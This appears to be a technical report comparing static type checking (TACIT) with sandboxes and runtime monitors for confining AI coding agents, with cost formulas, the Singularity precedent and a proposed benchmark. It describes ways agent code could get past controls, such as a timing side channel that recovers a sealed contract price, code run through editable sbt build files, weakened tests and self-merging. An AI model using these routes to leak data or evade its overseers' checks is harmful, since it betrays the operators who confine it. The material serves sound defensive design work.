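This program deletes the file only if p finishes. The checker's answer would therefore reveal whether p finishes, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for all programs. A practical checker accepts a program only if it can show that the program is harmless, so it would probably reject these two lines even if p ran forever.

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) describes how a checker can replace an undecidable rule with a stricter one that it can decide. No checker can always determine whether a program eventually stops, but a checker can determine whether a program stops within 100 steps. A program can read at most 100 symbols of input in 100 steps, so the checker can try every possible input up to that length. A checker that enforces the 100-step limit instead will reject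 a harmless program that needs 101 steps.

TACIT, the system that type-checks an agent's Scala code, makes a similar compromise. Suppose an agent adds this line to its work on a sealed contract:

```scala
contract.map(text => out.write("finished"))
```

The line writes the same word whatever the contract contains, so it reveals nothing about it. The compiler still rejects the line because the function uses the file `out`, and `map` accepts only functions that hold no capabilities. The agent can easily fix this by writing the word outside `map`.

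### A classification of policies

Hamlen and colleagues also consider a third method, rewriting. A rewriter changes a program before it runs so that it can't break the rule, but leaves the behavior of harmless programs the same. The following table shows which methods can enforce a policy exactly, stopping every violation without interfering with harmless programs:

| Policy | Static check | Monitor | Rewriting |
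|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The program never writes to the disk's boot sector | No | Yes | Yes |
| The program behaves as if a certain secret file did not exist | No | No | Yes |
| The program stops for at least one input | No | No | No |

The results for rewriting depend on which programs count as behaving the same. In the boot sector example, a monitor succeeds because it can wait until the program is about to write there. For the secret file, a rewriter can replace the program's directory listing with one that omits the file, without working out whether the program would have reacted to it. A sandbox does something similar when it hides a file from the agent, but this doesn't help with a contract that the agent has to read.

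Monitors can enforce every policy in the table that static checks can. This is because Hamlen and colleagues let the monitor read the program's code, so it could run the static check when the program loads. Schneider's monitors can't do this. Neither can a typical sandbox, because the kernel receives system calls, not the Scala source with its types. When a checker and a monitor receive different information, each may be able to enforce policies that the other can't.

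A monitor also has to be able to intervene in time. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to a program and cannot take it back. When the program reports that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another program. If the first program then uses the resource again, the monitor can detect the violation, but by then both programs have access. An access key creates the same problem for an agent sandbox. Once the agent's code has read the key, it may have copied it, so the sandbox has to refuse the read or keep the key outside.

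In principle, a monitor with memory can enforce a safety property over a run of any length. But Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of existing agent monitors cover only single steps or short sequences. They still consider runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce rules on agents, and in one study of household agents it reduced unsafe actions by about 65 percent.

### What TACIT leaves to the runtime

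Odersky and colleagues are open about what their type checker can't settle. One example is the actual path of a file. Suppose an agent's program has a capability `fs` for the project folder and contains this expression:

```scala
fs.access(name).read()
```

The compiler can confirm that the program holds `fs`, but `name` may come from a configuration file and have no value until the program runs. TACIT's library therefore checks the path at runtime and refuses any path outside the folder. It also limits commands and network hosts to allowlists.

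TACIT also relies on the runtime to catch and seal errors, as described earlier. Scala implements some early exits from loops and functions as exceptions, so the same mechanism covers them. The compiler prevents an exception from carrying a capability out of the code allowed to use it.

The type checker can't control programs that the agent's code starts, so protection against them is only as good as the command allowlist. Odersky and colleagues recommend listing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox where security is critical. They include sbt, a common Scala build tool, among their examples of safe commands. This seems optimistic, because sbt runs code from the project's build files, which the agent may be able to edit. Test runners have the same weakness, so an agent that runs tests needs a sandbox even if a compiler has checked all of its own code.

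Timing can leak a secret without any forbidden access:

```scala
contract.map(text => if price(text) > 500000 then longCalculation() else 0)
```

The function is pure and its result stays sealed, so the compiler accepts it. But an attacker who controls the agent could time the call and learn whether the price exceeds 500,000. If the price is a whole number of dollars below 2²⁰ (about a million), 20 calls that each halve the remaining range are enough to find it exactly.

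Odersky and colleagues exclude such leaks from their guarantee. A sandbox that checks only file and network access would miss them too. The runtime could delay every answer until a fixed deadline, but short calculations would then take as long as the longest one allowed. Limiting how many programs may process the same contract would slow the leak but not stop it. Odersky and colleagues suggest adding rate limits and logging to the capability library as future work.

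The compiler, the library and the software that runs accepted programs can all have flaws. Odersky and colleagues see sandboxes as a complement to TACIT because a sandbox can confine a program that escapes through a flaw in the language runtime. The types ensure that the agent's code can't pass capabilities to the trusted model that processes secrets, but the model's operator has to ensure that the model doesn't carry text from one request into the next.

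### Removing permissions before a task starts

An operator can also withhold permissions before the agent has written any code. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this with 600 synthetic requests to agents in six departments of a fictional company. There are 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email, and each request has a label listing the ones it needs. The agent receives a permission only if it passes three layers:

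1. A role ceiling lists everything that agents in the department may ever use.
2. A classifier reads the request and predicts which permissions this task needs. It is a small language model that Noyan trained on 500 of the requests.
3. Prohibitions remove one permission from a dangerous pair. For example, an agent that can read a database may not also make web requests, unless the company's policy authorizes its department to do both.

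Noyan weighted the permissions by risk and compared the results with an agent that held all 15. On the 100 requests held out for testing, the role ceiling removed 27.9 percent of the weighted total, and the ceiling and classifier together removed 84.4 percent. However, the 84.4 percent includes permissions that tasks needed, and 23 percent of the tasks lost at least one of these. Noyan had decided beforehand that this should happen to fewer than 10 percent of tasks in a usable system, but none of the classifier's settings met that limit.

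The prohibitions had no effect behind the classifier, because it never granted a forbidden pair. To find out what they would do if an attacker bypassed the classifier, Noyan applied them directly to the role ceilings:

| Department | Reduction in risk-weighted permissions | Legitimate tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 9 of 150 (6.0%) |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 28 of 90 (31.1%) |
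| Security | 11.5% | 20 of 90 (22.2%) |
| The other three | 0% | 0 of 270 |

The rules blocked so many tasks because a role ceiling covers the whole department's work. A security agent might need to make a web request without reading the database, but its ceiling includes both permissions, so the rule removed web access before the task began. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would not have used both permissions in the pair.

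Noyan therefore recommends applying the ceiling and classifier before the task starts and enforcing the prohibitions while it runs. The agent would keep both permissions until it used one of them, and the system would then refuse the other. This is close to Schneider's two-state monitor and should let those 56 tasks through.

Noyan did not test the runtime version, which would require a live agent and bring back refusals in the middle of a task. All the requests in the study were legitimate, so the results don't show how the layers would perform under attack. The classifier is an obvious target because it relies on the text of the request, which an attacker may be able to influence.

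### Checks for an agent that opens a pull request

Suppose an agent has to read a repository, fix a bug, run the tests and open a pull request, which is a proposal to merge its changes. The agent writes its file operations as typed programs and submits a plan for the order of its steps. All its code runs in microVMs, with a separate one for the tests. A small service outside them holds the key for the code-hosting site and opens the pull request. The developer could divide the checks as follows:

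| Risk | Check before execution | Check during execution | Test of the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads private files outside the repository | The compiler confirms that the code uses only the repository's file capability | The library follows links and checks the final path | Add a link to a decoy file outside the repository and try to read it |
| A secret in the repository ends up in the pull request | The compiler rejects code that copies sealed data into an ordinary file | The tests' microVM contains no secret files | Try to copy a fake key into the source code, then have a test search for it |
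| Test code sends data to an outsider | The plan checker confirms that the tests will start in their own microVM | A firewall allows connections only to the test database | Have a test contact a server that the team controls |
| The agent weakens a test | The compiler allows only reading of the test files | The test files are read-only in both microVMs | Try to change an assertion |
| The pull request contains untested changes | The plan checker requires a test run after the last edit | The service compares the changes with the version that passed the tests | Change one line after the tests pass, then request a pull request |
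| The agent merges its own changes | The plan checker rejects any plan with a merge | The service's key doesn't permit merging | Ask the service to merge |
| A program never stops | No exact check is possible | The harness ends the program at a time limit | Run an endless loop |

Which of the two kinds of check is more useful depends on the row. A static check best protects secrets that the agent has to process, because it can follow them through the program. For test code, the static check does little more than confirm where the code will run, so the firewall has to prevent the leak. The rule about untested changes is easy to verify for a plan with a fixed number of steps. It is harder to verify if the agent keeps editing until the tests pass, but the service can still compare the two versions at the end. A developer using TACIT might have to add a read-only file capability to its library.

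None of these checks can determine whether the bug fix is correct, so a person should still review the pull request.

The developer should also test each runtime check with the earlier checks turned off, using fake secrets. Otherwise the compiler may reject the test program before it reaches the sandbox, and a broken sandbox would go unnoticed. Noyan makes a similar point about the prohibitions, which seemed useless only while the classifier was in place. Each test should also try something the sandbox permits. For example, if a connection to the team's server fails, the test should then connect to the test database, because a network outage would block both.

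## Is static enforcement cheaper than a sandbox?

Odersky and colleagues write that a type system "imposes no monitoring overhead". Once the compiler accepts an agent's program, nothing has to track the program's data while it runs. CaMeL tracks data throughout execution.

The claim is true of the rules that the types enforce, but not of the file paths, commands and hosts that TACIT's library still checks at runtime. Static enforcement also adds work, because the compiler has to check every program the agent writes and the model has to rewrite the ones that fail. Whether this adds less overhead than a sandbox depends mainly on how often the agent writes new code and how much time it loses when a sandbox stops a program halfway.

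### A formula for the static check

Suppose again that an agent writes N code snippets in a session. On average, a static check adds this much time:

N(c + rm(t + c))

Here c is the time to check a snippet, r is the share of snippets that need a retry, and m is the average number of retries for those snippets. The model takes time t to write each new version, which the compiler must also check.

Let N = 20, c = 0.5 seconds, r = 0.05, m = 1.2 and t = 2 seconds. These values are illustrative, but c, r and m are within the ranges measured for TACIT.

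| Cost | Calculation | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| First check of every snippet | 20 × 0.5 s | 10 s |
| Retries | 20 × 0.05 × 1.2 × 2.5 s | 3 s |
| Total | | 13 s |

The static check takes about two and a half times as long as the sandbox in the earlier example, which added 5.24 seconds to a session of the same length. The static check handles a faulty snippet in 3 seconds instead of 5, but it also spends half a second on every snippet without a fault. The sandbox's 20,000 checks took 0.04 seconds altogether. These figures are calculated from assumed inputs, and a real system could differ in either direction.

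The result depends heavily on R, the recovery time after a refusal. The example session has one such refusal on average, so the sandbox adds 0.24 + R seconds. A static check that replaces the sandbox saves time only if R exceeds 12.76 seconds. If the developer also keeps the sandbox, its 0.24 seconds are spent either way, so R must exceed 13 seconds.

Both thresholds hold only if the static check catches every violation the sandbox would refuse. If it catches only half of them and the sandbox stays in place, the check prevents half a refusal per session and R must exceed 26 seconds.

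R can easily be that long if the refusal comes late in a task. An agent that investigates a security alert for ten minutes and then has to start again loses far more than 13 seconds. If it can ask for the missing approval and continue, it loses only the time spent waiting. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that rejecting a plan before it starts saves the model and tool calls it would have made, and leaves no changes to reverse or temporary sandboxes to remove.

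### When the answer changes

A faster checker changes the result more than anything else in the formula:

| Time per check (c) | Static total | Break-even R if the check replaces the sandbox | Break-even R if the sandbox stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 s | 2.42 s | 2.18 s | 2.42 s |
| 0.1 s | 4.52 s | 4.28 s | 4.52 s |
| 0.5 s | 13 s | 12.76 s | 13 s |
| 1 s | 23.6 s | 23.36 s | 23.6 s |

If R stays at 5 seconds, the static check takes less time than the sandbox when c is below about 0.13 seconds. The formula also leaves out the compiler's startup time, and the compiler is slower until it has warmed up.

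TACIT's checks are fairly fast because every function's type lists the capabilities it may hold, so the compiler can check one function at a time. CaMeL avoids a harder analysis by forbidding agents to define their own functions. Odersky and colleagues argue that allowing such functions, while still guaranteeing safety before the program runs, would require tracing data precisely through functions that call other functions. In the worst case, the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the program.

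Adding more snippets of the same kind barely changes the threshold for replacing the sandbox, because the time each method takes grows at a similar rate. With 100 snippets, the threshold rises from 12.76 to 12.92 seconds. It falls to 8.96 seconds if the harness starts a new sandbox for every snippet, because the static check then avoids 20 startups.

Static checking adds less time when the agent does the same work in fewer programs. Suppose it writes 4 long programs instead of 20 short ones, with the same number of operations and still one faulty program per session. If each check still takes half a second, the first checks take 2 seconds and the retries 3, for a total of 5. The sandbox still adds 5.24 seconds, so the static check is now slightly faster. Using both also adds 5.24 seconds, because the static check prevents the one refusal. Longer programs would probably take somewhat longer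 to compile, which could make the static check slower than the sandbox again.

Some agents already write one program for a whole task. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) describes Baya, which writes a program to operate a website. The program calls a model while running only if it needs one, for example to classify a review. In 616 of 627 executions, no model received any of the website's content while the program ran. An agent like this would need only one round of static checks per task. Writing one program for the whole task doesn't suit an agent that edits code in response to test results.

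Static checks also have an advantage when a program runs many times or performs many operations, because the time they take depends on the program's text. In the earlier example, the sandbox took 10 seconds to check the build's 5 million system calls. A compiler might still take half a second for its checks, but the developer would need the sandbox anyway for the tools that the build starts.

### Costs outside the formula

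The two totals are for different kinds of protection. Only the sandbox can confine a test runner, while keeping a confidential contract out of requests to a permitted service requires the type checker. A company that has to protect the contract may reasonably accept 13 extra seconds, but a developer with no secrets in the project may see little reason to.

The type checker also takes work to set up. TACIT's reusable library is about 1,000 lines, written once for all agents, but each new kind of work needs an interface that describes the available tools and their data as Scala types. Odersky and colleagues' interfaces for airline and retail tasks were a few hundred lines each, about as long as the ordinary tool descriptions they replaced. An agent can draft an interface from those descriptions, but a person should review it before anyone relies on it.

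Adding static checks saves time only after many sessions, because the interfaces take time to write and review. If R is 18 seconds, adding a static check to the sandbox saves 5 seconds per session. At that rate, a team that spends 16 hours writing and reviewing an interface needs 11,520 sessions to recover the time. Better protection is therefore a stronger reason to adopt types than speed.

Sandboxes take effort to adopt too, as the users whom Prasakis surveyed reported, so a fair comparison should include setup time for both approaches.

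Static enforcement and sandboxes both need a policy. Rashidi considers it plausible that mistakes in policies cause at least as much risk as failures to enforce them, but nobody knows which kind of policy people write with fewer mistakes.

A check can also block legitimate work completely. The formula covers snippets that eventually pass, but not tasks the agent has to abandon. If this happens in 1 percent of sessions and a person then spends ten minutes finishing the task, it adds an average of 6 seconds per session, more than the sandbox's total of 5.24 seconds. The same calculation applies to a sandbox whose policy is too strict. Dantas and colleagues found no approach that is reliable and scalable, accepts every safe plan, and preserves the agent's usefulness.

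Irreversible damage may matter more than these delays. Suppose a program emails customers about a refund, and the sandbox then blocks it from recording the refund. If such an accident happens once in 4,500 sessions and takes 10 hours to sort out, it adds 8 seconds to the average session. That makes up the difference between the static check's 13 seconds and the 5 seconds of recovery it saves.

A static check helps only if it would have rejected the program. It would not prevent the same accident if the server storing the refunds failed after the emails were sent.

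### Singularity, an operating system that used both

The closest precedent for this comparison is Singularity, an experimental operating system from Microsoft Research. Most operating systems use the processor's hardware to keep each program out of the others' memory. Singularity could use a type checker instead. It accepted an untrusted program only if the compiler could verify that the program would never create a reference to memory it didn't own.

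The idea was much older. The blog microkerneldude (2008) traces it to Burroughs mainframes from 1961 and argues that every form of protection adds some overhead.

In *Deconstructing Process Isolation* (2006), Aiken, Fähndrich and colleagues measured both methods on one computer. They started with a version of Singularity that relied on language safety alone, then turned on the hardware protections in stages. One benchmark compiled Singularity's kernel, a task that is mostly calculation within a single process. The other read 50,000 files, and each read passed messages between the application, the file system and the disk driver.

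| Hardware protection added | Extra time, compiling | Extra time, reading files |
|---|---|---|
| Address translation only | About 2.5% | 6.3% |
| Application separated from the kernel, as in a conventional system | About 2.5% | 33.0% |
| Every process separated from the others | About 2.5% | 37.7% |

Hardware isolation added little overhead for a program that mostly worked alone, but a lot for programs that communicated constantly. Without it, one process could send a message by passing a reference to the data. The system didn't have to copy the data because the type checker ensured that the sender couldn't use it afterwards. When processes had separate address spaces, the system usually had to make a copy.

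Language safety also added runtime overhead, because a compiler can't always prove that a program will stay within the bounds of an array, so it inserts checks that run with the program. When Aiken and colleagues removed these checks, the compiling benchmark took 4.5 percent fewer processor cycles and the file benchmark 4.7 percent fewer. Language safety therefore added slightly more overhead than hardware protection on the compiling benchmark and far less on the file benchmark.

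Type-checking an agent's code is unlikely to bring similar savings, because the timings exclude the time spent verifying the programs. An operating system can verify a program once and run it for years, but an agent often runs a snippet once and then writes another. In the example above, first-time checks of the snippets take 10 of the 13 seconds.

TACIT also runs on ordinary operating systems, which already use hardware to separate processes. Adding a type checker doesn't remove that separation, so it can't eliminate the 33 percent overhead. An agent sandbox adds other overhead that the Singularity measurements don't include, such as running a proxy or a second kernel, or starting a virtual machine.

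An agent's workload also differs from the one in the Singularity experiment. Hardware protection increased the time for a simple call to Singularity's kernel from 80 to 304 processor cycles, a difference of about 0.12 microseconds on the experiment's 1.8 GHz processor. An agent would have to make about 8 million such calls to add one second, and it may wait longer than that for a single response from the model. Singularity also required untrusted programs to be written in a safe language, which ruled out C++, whereas a coding agent has to run whatever tools the project uses.

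Aiken and colleagues depended on a large, complex compiler, and an error in it could have let one program into another's memory. They were working on a compiler that would attach to each program a proof of safety that a much smaller program could check. Until it was ready, they considered hardware protection valuable as a second layer. Singularity let an administrator choose which processes received this protection, much as a developer might put only an agent's test runs in a microVM.

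### The missing head-to-head test

Rashidi's 2026 survey includes five papers on isolation and six on access control. None of them compares an isolation system with an access-control system on a shared benchmark. One access-control system reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6 percent to zero under a strict policy, and one sandbox intercepted every high-risk command in its designer's tests. Each paper used a different set of attacks, so these figures don't show which system is better.

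Even less research compares static checks with sandboxes. Many of the survey's access-control systems allow or block each action as the agent attempts it, so they are not static in the sense used here. The survey's only paper on static analysis tests a separate question, whether agents can write secure C and C++ code.

Rashidi names two benchmarks that could be used to compare the two approaches, SandboxEscapeBench and RedCode. RedCode contains more than 4,000 tests of whether agents will run or write risky code. The survey's search was not exhaustive, so it may have missed a relevant comparison, but no later paper appears to have made one as of October 2026. The three-scenario study by Adam and colleagues, described earlier, comes close. It compared a fixed sandbox with code analysis, but it analyzed the code of the agent's tools, not code the agent had written.

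Testing two protections separately doesn't show how well they work together. Suppose a sandbox stops 60 of 100 attacks and a type checker stops 70. If the type checker stops all 60 that the sandbox stops, using both still stops only 70. If it stops only 30 of those 60, using both stops all 100. The individual scores are the same in both cases, but the protections are near substitutes in the first and complements in the second.

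A fair test would therefore need four versions of one agent: unprotected, with a sandbox, with a type checker, and with both. Everything else should stay the same:

| Hold constant | Reason |
|---|---|
| Model, settings and prompts | A more cautious model could make a weak protection look strong |
| Programming language | Writing whole programs may help an agent regardless of type checks, so all four versions should write Scala |
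| Tasks and attacks | Each protection should face the attacks that the other was built to stop |
| Rules in plain language | A stricter policy stops more attacks but also blocks more work |
| Time allowed for writing the policy | Extra hours of tuning would favor one protection |
| Computer and startup state | A warmed-up compiler should not compete with a sandbox that has to start from nothing |
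| Retry limits and approvals | An agent that may try again or ask a person will finish more tasks |

The attacks should include a hostile test script and a leak between two permitted operations, since each is an attack that one of the protections can't stop. Attackers should also be able to study each protection and adapt to it. The researchers should detect harm by recording changed files and outgoing data, as Singh and Srinivasa did, instead of relying on a protection's own rules or logs.

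Dantas and colleagues recommend measuring the safe success rate, the share of tasks an agent completes correctly without breaking a rule. This measure penalizes protections that prevent harm by stopping the agent from working. The test should also report elapsed time, model fees, machine costs and the hours people spend on setup, approvals and repairs. It should separately count failures that leave work half finished, because R depends on them.

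The test would need many attacks to tell two strong protections apart. A protection with no leaks in 120 independent trials could still plausibly have a true leak rate as high as 2.5 percent. Ruling out a rate above 1 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 300 trials without a leak.
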